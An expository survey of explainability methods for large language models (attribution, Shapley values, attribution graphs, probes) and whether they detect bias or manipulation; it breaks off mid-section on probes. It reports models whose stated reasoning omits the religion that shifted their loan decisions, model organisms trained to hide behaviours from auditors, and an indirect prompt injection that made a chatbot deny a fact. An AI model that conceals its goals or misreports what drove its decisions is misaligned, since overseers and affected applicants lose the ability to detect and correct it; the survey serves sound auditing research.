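# Explainability methods for large language models and whether they reveal bias or manipulation

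## What counts as an explanation, a bias and a manipulation

Explainability is the study of how to present a machine-learning model's behaviour in terms people can understand. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of numerical parameters learned from text, and nobody can tell by reading them why the model approved one loan application and rejected another. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that explanations give users grounds for trusting an output and help developers find unintended biases and other faults. An explanation used to find faults has to meet a high standard, because it may leave out the fault itself.

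### From text to answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most language models use a design called the Transformer, in which a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list at every layer. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so the model produces its output, such as a verdict on a loan application, one token at a time.

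Developers make an assistant by training a base model to predict text, then training it further on example conversations and people's preferences. Many assistants write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates its answer from both the question and this text, so the reasoning can affect the answer. However, the reasoning may leave out other factors that also affected the answer.

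### A shift and a judgement about the shift

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. In one pair, the model rejected one version and approved the other. In its reasoning, it cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, calling it insurmountable in the rejection and outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. It did not cite religion in either case. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often.

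Arcuschin and colleagues call this a bias in a descriptive sense, meaning a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input. Whether the shift is unfair is a separate judgement, and some shifts are clearly fair. The compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives men and women different answers about their draft obligations is biased in this sense but correct. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) collect many such cases in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, such as a synagogue that may lawfully restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. They also reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat identical handling of all groups as the ideal, so a model could score perfectly on those 32 and still wrongly tell men and women that they have the same draft obligations.

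Even where a difference looks suspect, people disagree about which criterion of fairness it breaks. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) sets out the main criteria. Statistical parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), where Ŷ is the decision and A the protected attribute. Equalised odds requires the same rate in each group among people with the same true outcome, such as applicants who would repay. When the groups differ in how often they repay, a model cannot in general satisfy both criteria and also give probabilities that mean the same thing for each group. An explanation can therefore show, at best, that religion affected a decision, but it cannot settle which of these standards a lender ought to meet.

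### Four things called manipulation

The word "manipulation" covers at least four different problems in this literature, and success against one is weak evidence of success against another.

Someone may plant text in the input. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies describes a 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that includes direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct injection an attacker types instructions to the model, while in indirect injection the attacker places them in a web page or document that the model will later read. SC Magazine's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* reports that researchers used indirect injection to make Bing's chatbot deny that Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize. An explanation of that output would succeed if it pointed to the planted passage.

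An attacker or a careless developer who controls training can alter the model itself, which may leave no suspicious passage to point to. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and was further trained not to reveal it when asked. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse.

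An output can also manipulate the person who reads it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers facts and evidence and leaves the person free to weigh them. The study defines deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, instead requires that the system covertly steer the user toward an objective the user cannot see. A high-pressure sales pitch with an obvious aim could therefore meet the DeepMind definition but not this one. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues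 found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, which makes manipulation harder to detect from the text alone.

Finally, someone can make the explanation itself misleading. Popoola and Sheppard review work in which researchers built discriminatory models, none of them language models, that made LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring the input, show innocent-looking reasons. This and related results lead them to the sweeping conclusion that no method applied to a finished model from outside can certify that its reasoning is fair. A method that cannot meet that demanding standard may still catch many biased models whose makers did nothing to hide the bias.

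### Three families of explanation

Attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. In the loan example, a good attribution would give the sentence about religion a high score.

Other methods analyse the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to predict a property, such as the applicant's gender. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. An activation verbaliser is a second language model trained to describe activations in words.

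The remaining family of explanations takes the least work to produce, because the model writes them itself, either in a chain of thought or when asked afterwards to explain its answer.

The methods an investigator can use depend on their access to the model. Black-box methods need only inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use the model's internals. Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025) sort published techniques this way in *Towards Transparent AI* and list probing as white-box. Attribution methods can be either type. Deleting a word and running the model again is a black-box method, but computing how sensitive the output is to the numbers representing each token requires the internals, which companies selling access to their models seldom give to outsiders.

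Zhao and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one output, from global explanations, which concern the whole model. Because a bias is a systematic shift, even a correct local explanation shows only one instance of it, and someone has to examine many inputs to find the pattern.

### Faithful or merely convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work relies on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, as when a judge relies on the convincing but unfaithful reasons a program gives for predicting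 that a defendant will reoffend.

People cannot tell the two apart by inspection. If they understood the model well enough to check its explanation, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users make better decisions does not solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would become more accurate, even though the highlights do not reflect how the system reached its answers.

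Reasons written by a language model deserve particular suspicion. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that such explanations are plausible by default because of how developers train the models. Training on human writing and human approval rewards text that sounds like a good reason, but it does not directly check whether that reason matches the model's computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful, yes or no. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. The degree of faithfulness is difficult to measure. Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. When Sun and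 co-workers trained models to do better on one measure of faithful reasoning text, the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. Two papers that both report "faithfulness" may therefore have measured different things.

### The counterfactual test

Researchers usually get around this difficulty by establishing a fact about the model that an explanation should match. They change one thing in the input, run the model again and see whether the output changes.

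Arcuschin and colleagues give the test a precise form. For each input x they write one version x⁺ that promotes an attribute and another, x⁻, that diminishes it, and record the model's yes-or-no decision on both. Let D⁺ be the set of inputs for which the model accepts only the x⁺ version, and D⁻ the set for which it accepts only x⁻. If the attribute makes no systematic difference, the two sets should be about the same size, since random variation in the model's answers produces flips in both directions. A standard statistical test, McNemar's, tells the researchers whether the imbalance is larger than chance would explain. The size of the bias over n inputs is

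Δ = (|D⁺| − |D⁻|) / n.

A shift of 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 loan applications means that roughly 90 more decisions flipped in one direction than in the other.

If inserting a word changes the answer, a faithful explanation of the answer should mention that word. Arcuschin and colleagues call a bias unverbalised if the imbalance is statistically significant and the model's reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. In the loan task, the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of those responses.

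Sun reports the objection that tests of this kind only compare outputs, so they measure whether a model is consistent with itself and not whether the same internal computation produced both the answer and the explanation. This objection casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure. A model may pass because it mentions the decisive word by luck or because it mentions everything. But if it regularly omits an attribute that changed its answers, readers who rely on its explanations will miss that attribute, whatever computation produced them. Some researchers reply that the reasoning text may simply have been too short to include every influence. Even if that is why the attribute was omitted, the explanation is no more useful for finding bias.

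### Why a changed answer does not show the mechanism

No single edit to a job application changes race and nothing else. If replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" changes a model's decision, the cause may not be race alone. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) found that the race, ethnicity and gender associated with a first name affect a model's behaviour, and that the number of tokens the model splits the name into has a separate effect. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds that a name can mix ancestry or class with broader cultural cues. Edits to other details can also change the race a reader infers. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) points out that changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, would change the race that a reader most likely associates with a résumé, and might well have a different effect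 from changing the name.

Control edits help to narrow down why a model's score changed. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, studied a search model that scores how well a document matches a query. Swapping one person's name for another changed the score by 11.4% on average, compared with 13.7% for invented strings and 1.5% for numerals. An audit that compared names only with numerals, or used no controls, could easily mistake sensitivity to unusual spelling for sensitivity to race. Kong's comparison is rough, because it used only five pairs of substitutions for each kind of edit, and an invented string also removes a recognisable name.

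Clean edits would not remove the problem entirely. A model might respond to a name directly, or infer from it that the applicant speaks a second language and respond to that. Both routes give the same changed answer. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose method is black-box, say that separating such routes would take a different kind of analysis. White-box methods might provide it.

### Scores, false alarms and baselines

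Many methods give an output a score rather than a yes-or-no label, and a higher score means the output is more likely to be biased or deceptive. Researchers commonly summarize the performance of such a detector with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a deception detector, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

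Someone must also choose the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that cross it. Even a low rate can produce more false alarms than true ones when deception is rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, a detector that catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 5% raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Such a detector could easily have an AUROC above 0.9, and it would look excellent in an experiment where half the answers are deceptive. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Arcuschin and colleagues accepted this trade-off, preferring to overlook some real biases rather than report ones that are not there.

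A success rate also means little without a baseline, the result of doing the same task without the method. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model investigate their altered models and allowed it ten guesses at each hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, so a tool with which it succeeds in 35% of runs adds nothing. One white-box technique, which pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the rate to 22.3%.

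### What different studies can establish

Researchers can test an explanation by planting a bias or a piece of text and checking whether the explanation points to it. Because they know the right answer, they can count hits, misses and false alarms exactly. However, a planted cause may not resemble a natural one.

Audits of altered models are a harder test, because the investigator does not know what to look for. They raise the same concern about artificiality, which AuditBench supports. It found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, so an auditing method's success rate depends partly on how the target model was trained.

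Studies of models in development or in use avoid that problem because nobody planted the biases they examine. A counterfactual test can confirm a particular finding, but researchers have no complete list of the biases to check against, so they cannot know how much they missed.

Studies of human readers test whether people who see an explanation notice a biased or manipulative output more often than people who do not. Only these studies directly measure the benefit to users. They cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example illustrates, and a faithful explanation may fail this test because nobody reads it closely.

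## Scoring the input by attribution: how it works and what theory guarantees

Attribution methods explain a number, so an investigator must first turn the model's output into one. For a loan decision, this could be the probability that the model's next word is "approve". The method then divides some part of that number among the words, sentences or fields of the application.

Suppose an application contains a name and a postcode that both hint at the applicant's ethnicity, and the model gives it an approval score of 0.58. With everything else held fixed, the score would be 0.60 with either cue alone and 0.70 with neither. The two cues are largely redundant, because adding the second lowers the score by only 0.02. These scores are enough to work out what most of the common methods would report.

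### Deleting one part at a time

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, is the simplest method. The investigator deletes one part of the input, runs the model again and subtracts the new score from the original one. The loan score is 0.58 with the full input and 0.60 without the name, so the name's attribution is 0.58 − 0.60 = −0.02. The postcode's attribution is the same. The minus sign means the cue lowers the chance of approval.

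Occlusion is a black-box method and needs one extra run for each part of the input. If a service returns text but no probabilities, the investigator can estimate the score by asking for many answers and counting the approvals, which multiplies the number of runs.

Zhao and colleagues point out that deleting parts of the input one by one ignores the correlations between them. In this example, the two attributions add up to −0.04, but deleting both cues would raise the score by 0.12.

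### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone with access to a model's internals can score every token without rerunning the model for each one. A token enters the model as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Software can compute it for all tokens at once, with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. A common variant, input-times-gradient, multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results for each token. This estimates how much the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant throughout.

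The gradient often changes as the input changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, a word can score zero because it has already had its full effect.

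Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, the software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. In the example above, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1.

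To apply this to the loan, we can fade in the name and the postcode gradually, using a for the name and b for the postcode, each going from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The formula 0.70 − 0.10a − 0.10b + 0.08ab matches all four known scores. The slope for the name is −0.10 + 0.08b. In the actual application b is 1, so the gradient is −0.02, the same as the occlusion score. Along the straight line from neither cue to both, b rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the slope averages −0.06, which is the name's integrated gradient. The postcode's is also −0.06, so together they account for the whole drop from 0.70 to 0.58.

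This last property, called completeness, means that the attributions sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by listing such properties, or axioms, because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. They prove that among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the one that follows a straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several other sets of axioms also single out integrated gradients, but that each proof fixes the kind of method and the path in advance. The axioms therefore justify the method only to someone who already accepts those choices.

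### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes many random combinations of words and runs the model on each resulting text. It gives more weight to the texts that resemble the original, then fits a simple linear formula g that predicts the model's score from which words are present. The coefficients of g are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the fitting problem as

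minimise over g: L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L is the weighted error between g and the model f, π is the weighting and Ω penalises complicated formulas.

The attributions depend on the weighting π. If LIME weights all four versions of the loan application equally and applies no penalty, each cue gets −0.06. If it gives almost no weight to the version that lacks both cues, because that version is furthest from the original, each gets about −0.02. LIME's developers chose the weighting by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee show that as a result the attributions may not add up to the model's output.

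Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, takes its weights from game theory. It treats the parts of the input as players who join a team one by one, and credits each with the change it causes on joining, averaged over every possible order. If F is the set of all parts and v(S) is the model's score when only the parts in S are present, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

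In the loan example, the name and postcode can be added in two orders. Adding the name first lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.60, a change of −0.10. Adding it after the postcode lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.58, a change of −0.02. The average change from adding the name is −0.06.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the model's output, absent parts get zero, and a part's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives fuller proofs of this result. The attributions are unique only for a given definition of v(S), which the investigator must choose, including what the model receives in place of a missing part.

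Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree, even though theorems support both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input at 1, because it alone determines the output along the whole line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer to the other somewhat subjective.

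Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every combination of parts, which means about a million runs for 20 words and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Lundberg and Lee reduced the number of runs with Kernel SHAP, which applies LIME's procedure to a sample of combinations, weighted so that the result approximates Shapley values. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the computation needed for long texts as a limit on large-scale use. Investigators often score whole sentences instead of words to reduce this computation.

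### Attention weights

The attention mechanism computes a weight for how much each token draws on each earlier one, and an investigator with access to the model's internals can read these weights from a single run. Each layer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, so the investigator has to decide how to combine them. The weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word helped or harmed an application. Two models could also produce the same four loan scores with different attention weights.

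| Method | Access needed | Model runs for one explanation | Attribution of each loan cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Output scores | One per part, plus the original | −0.02 |
| Input-times-gradient | Internals | One, plus a gradient computation | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | Internals | 20 to 300, each with a gradient computation | −0.06 |
| LIME | Output scores | As many as the investigator samples, often hundreds | Between −0.02 and −0.06 |
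| Shapley values | Output scores | 2ⁿ for n parts if exact, fewer with sampling | −0.06 |
| Attention weights | Internals | One | Not determined by the scores |

### How redundant cues hide a bias

Suppose the lender approves applications that score at least 0.65. An investigator deletes the name, which gives a score of 0.60, and the lender still rejects the application. Restoring the name and deleting the postcode instead has the same result. Each test suggests that the deleted cue made no difference to the decision, but deleting both raises the score to 0.70 and the applicant gets the loan. A developer who responded to complaints by removing only names from applications would remove just 0.02 of the 0.12 penalty.

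Shapley values do better here because they assign each cue an effect three times as large. But they split the penalty among all the cues that carry the same information. If ten interchangeable details, such as a school, a first language and a club membership, shared a penalty of 0.12, each would get −0.012 and might rank below an ordinary fact about income.

The investigator can solve this by deleting all the suspect details together as one part, which gives the correct −0.12. That only works for cues the investigator already suspects. A 100-word text contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples of words, so testing every small group soon takes a lot of computation.

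Redundancy causes a different problem when a developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider two correlated features that are equally useful for a prediction. Depending on the random seed, training may produce a model that relies more on one or the other. They prove that no ranking of the features can reflect each model, stay the same across such retrainings, and always put one feature above the other. In their credit example, the features are annual income and debt-to-income ratio, and SHAP may rank either as the main reason for a refusal, depending on the seed. They found such unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

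Caraker and colleagues conclude that audits for proxy discrimination that rely on SHAP rankings are unreliable when features are correlated. This is a fair warning against general statements such as "lenders' models use postcodes more than names". It matters less to an applicant rejected by one particular model, because the attribution may be right about that model even if the next version differs. The researchers propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties, but this would take far too much computation for a large language model.

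### What it means for a word to be absent

All the loan attributions compare the application with a version that lacks the cue. Someone looking for bias needs to compare it with an otherwise identical application from another group. The model might give 0.58 to every application that includes a name and a postcode, whatever group they suggest, perhaps because it scores complete applications lower. Each cue would then still get a Shapley value of −0.06, even though the model treated the groups alike.

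The remedy is to use as the baseline the same application with a name and postcode typical of the other group. The attributions would then sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two applications, which is zero for this even-handed model but not for a biased one. Sundararajan and colleagues instead recommend a neutral baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image, and suggest all-zero embeddings for text. Zhao and colleagues report that there is still no clear criterion for choosing a baseline. At least for questions about bias, investigators should choose the one that gives the comparison they care about.

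A neutral baseline also creates a technical problem, because an application with words deleted, or with all embeddings set to zero, is unlike the text the model was trained on. If the score changes, it may be because the deleted word mattered or because the model handles damaged text poorly. Zhao and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which a model stays highly confident after so many deletions that the question no longer makes sense. SHAP commonly fills gaps with values from other examples as if the features were independent, which can pair a rural postcode with a city-centre street. Integrated gradients have a similar problem, because the points on the line between baseline and input are blends of embeddings that correspond to no word.

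Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the hole by averaging over the words that could have filled it. For a prompt p, a response r and the token at position μ, their score is

A_μ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with position μ unknown) ].

The denominator is a weighted average of the response's probability, computed with each token of the vocabulary placed at position μ in turn. Each token's weight is the probability the model assigns to it at that position, so implausible substitutes have almost no effect. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which are easy to obtain only when the investigator runs the model locally.

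Redundant cues would be a problem for this method too. If the rest of an application makes the applicant's name easy to guess, for instance because it appears again in the signature, the most likely substitute for the name is the name itself. The numerator and denominator are then almost equal, so the score is close to zero.

### The impossibility theorems

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if the input changed, for example whether a higher credit score would help an applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot guarantee better predictions than guessing.

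Take an applicant x and a feature j, such as the credit score. An investigator wants to know which of two behaviours, g⁰ or g¹, the model has as the feature varies within a distance δ of its actual value. In g⁰ the approval score might rise with the credit score, and in g¹ it might fall. The investigator sees only the attribution and may use any rule to decide. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that behave like g⁰, that the rule correctly keeps g⁰. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that behave like g¹, that it correctly rejects g⁰. The theorem states that

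specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A person who ignored the model and rejected g⁰ at random 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which meets this limit.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
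- The feature can take values in a range around its actual value, and the baseline includes some values in that range that are more than δ away.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The result is easiest to understand for a model that uses only the credit score. Completeness and linearity then imply that the attribution equals the model's output for this applicant minus its average output over the baseline. Suppose two models both give the applicant 0.6, but near the applicant's credit score, one model's output rises with the score and the other's falls. Changing their outputs for credit scores far from the applicant's can make both average 0.6 over the baseline. Both attributions are then zero, so no rule that uses the attribution alone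 can tell the models apart.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on the images. None of these networks was a language model, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often attributions mislead on text.

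The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient is correct by definition, but complete and linear methods can still fail because they also depend on the distant baseline. The investigator can also skip attribution and query the model repeatedly near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

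The theorem assumes continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for discrete features with more than a few values. A word that can only be present or absent has two values, and an investigator can measure the effect of deleting it directly. But a name in the input could be replaced by thousands of others, and an attribution measured against a blank does not determine how the model would treat any of them. To find that out, an investigator has to run the counterfactual test.

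### Old disputes about which method to trust

Early users of attribution mostly judged it by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and co-workers tested methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same picture, so those pictures could not have been explaining what the network had learned. Plain gradients passed, but the test only rules out methods whose output barely depends on the model's parameters, and a method that passes may still be wrong.

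Researchers then disputed whether attention explains a model's predictions. Shilpika and colleagues recount that in 2019 Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation and how one tests it.

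Later experiments support parts of both positions. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention and gradient attributions on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and counted how many the attribution beat. On short film reviews, attention beat gradients, which often gave their highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of the sentence. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and method, the attributions did worse than random tokens.

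The result also depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed the other tokens. For one Llama model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat 86.4% of random sets when they deleted the remaining tokens, but only 42.6% when they replaced those tokens with words from other examples. The test has the same off-distribution problem as the methods, so a high faithfulness score from only one way of removing tokens is weak evidence. They also found no detectable correlation between these results and how well the highlighted words matched those people had marked as important.

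Investigators who run several attribution methods have reason not to trust a result just because the methods agree. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and simpler methods with the measured effects of direct interventions, using the features of a sparse autoencoder as the inputs to score. Agreement among the methods did not track agreement with the measured effects. The attributions did much better than chance at locating sentiment that the researchers had inserted into a text, but failed to locate where they had deleted it. Disagreement between methods does not prove error either. In the loan example, −0.02 and −0.06 are both correct, one as the effect of a single deletion and the other as an average over the orders of arrival.

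### When the model reasons before it answers

The methods so far explain one number, but a language model that writes a paragraph makes hundreds of successive predictions. The usual solution keeps the generated text fixed, explains each of its tokens separately and adds up the scores that each word of the prompt receives. This can badly understate a prompt word's influence on the answer when the model writes out its reasoning first. Suppose the model writes "the applicant lives in a high-risk area" and then "reject". If an investigator deletes the postcode from the prompt but keeps the reasoning, "reject" remains just as likely, because the reasoning already contains what the model took from the postcode.

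Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a framework called CAGE. They apply an ordinary attribution method to every generated token or sentence, scoring the earlier generated text as well as the prompt. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each token or sentence sum to 1. These scores become the weights of arrows that run from earlier text to later text in a graph. Walker and Ewetz then multiply the weights along each path from the prompt to the answer.

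Suppose 10% of the direct influence on "reject" comes from the postcode, 30% from the applicant's income and 60% from the sentence about the high-risk area. Of the influence on that sentence, 90% comes from the postcode and 10% from income. The postcode's total influence is therefore 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.64, and the income's is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.36. Counting only direct influence would have made income look three times as important as the postcode.

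For a longer text, let A be the table of direct influences, with a row for each piece of text and a column for each piece that might have influenced it. The table of total influences is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers paths with one intermediate step, A³ paths with two, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because later text never influences earlier text.

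Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and measured how many of the original sentences got a reasonable share of the credit for the answer. CAGE did better than adding up direct influences in 17 of 20 comparisons. With a deletion method on one Qwen model, the proportion of original sentences with a reasonable share rose from 19% to 44%, so most still got too much credit or too little. CAGE also did better in all 80 comparisons in which they deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original text fell. Those comparisons replaced the deleted sentences with end-of-text markers, so they have the same weakness as other deletion tests.

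Two of CAGE's simplifications matter for finding bias. It discards negative scores, so the explanation would omit a name that counted against an applicant whom the model approved anyway. Its influences always sum to 1, so they show a word's share of the credit but not how far the word moved the decision. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a description of the model's internal computation.

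### Training a model so that its attributions are faithful

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these difficulties to training. Developers train a model to predict text, which doesn't give the question "what if this word were absent?" a definite answer. The paper defines an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input. Validity requires those interventions to be of a kind included in the model's training.

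Both conditions must refer to a particular set of interventions, because an attribution can be faithful for one kind of change and unfaithful for another. In the loan example, occlusion predicts the effect of deleting either cue alone but not the effect of deleting both. The Shapley values add up to the right total for deleting both but overstate the effect of each single deletion by 0.04. No pair of scores can add up to the correct effect in both cases, because the single deletions require −0.02 each and the joint deletion requires a total of −0.12.

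To secure validity, Madsen and colleagues, a team at the company Guide Labs, trained a model called Steerling-8B to reconstruct random tokens that they had replaced with a special mask token. The mask thus came to stand for "no information here", and it serves as the baseline for integrated gradients. This baseline is better than zeros or gaps, but the model was not trained on the blends of masked and whole tokens that integrated gradients also uses. The mask also does not remove the need for agreement, since a model trained this way can still respond to redundant cues, as the loan model does.

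Steerling-8B also passes its predictions through a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, along with unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The score for each output token is the sum of the contributions from these three parts, so each concept's contribution can be calculated exactly. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability measures as the model grows, but all four concern the concepts, and none compares the scores of input words with the effects of masking those words.

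This method is little help for examining an existing chatbot because it has to be part of training, though Madsen and colleagues note earlier work that added masking during fine-tuning. The labels can also be wrong even when the arithmetic is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score would correctly measure how much the concept affected the output, but someone searching the list of concepts for gender would not find it.

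## Reading a model's activations: how it works and what theory guarantees

Unlike Steerling-8B, an ordinary chatbot has no layer of labelled concepts, but its activations may encode an applicant's gender or ethnicity even if the application states neither. An attribution can show that the postcode lowered the score, but not what the model inferred from it, so researchers look for such inferences in the activations. An activation, written h below, usually consists of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

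### Linear probes

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model's activations contain the applicant's gender. The investigator collects 1,000 applications from people whose gender is on record, deletes explicit mentions of it, runs the model on each application, and records the activation at one layer and one token. This is often the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first word of its answer there. Each activation gets a label y, 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The investigator sets aside 300 activations for testing and fits the probe to the other 700.

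A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

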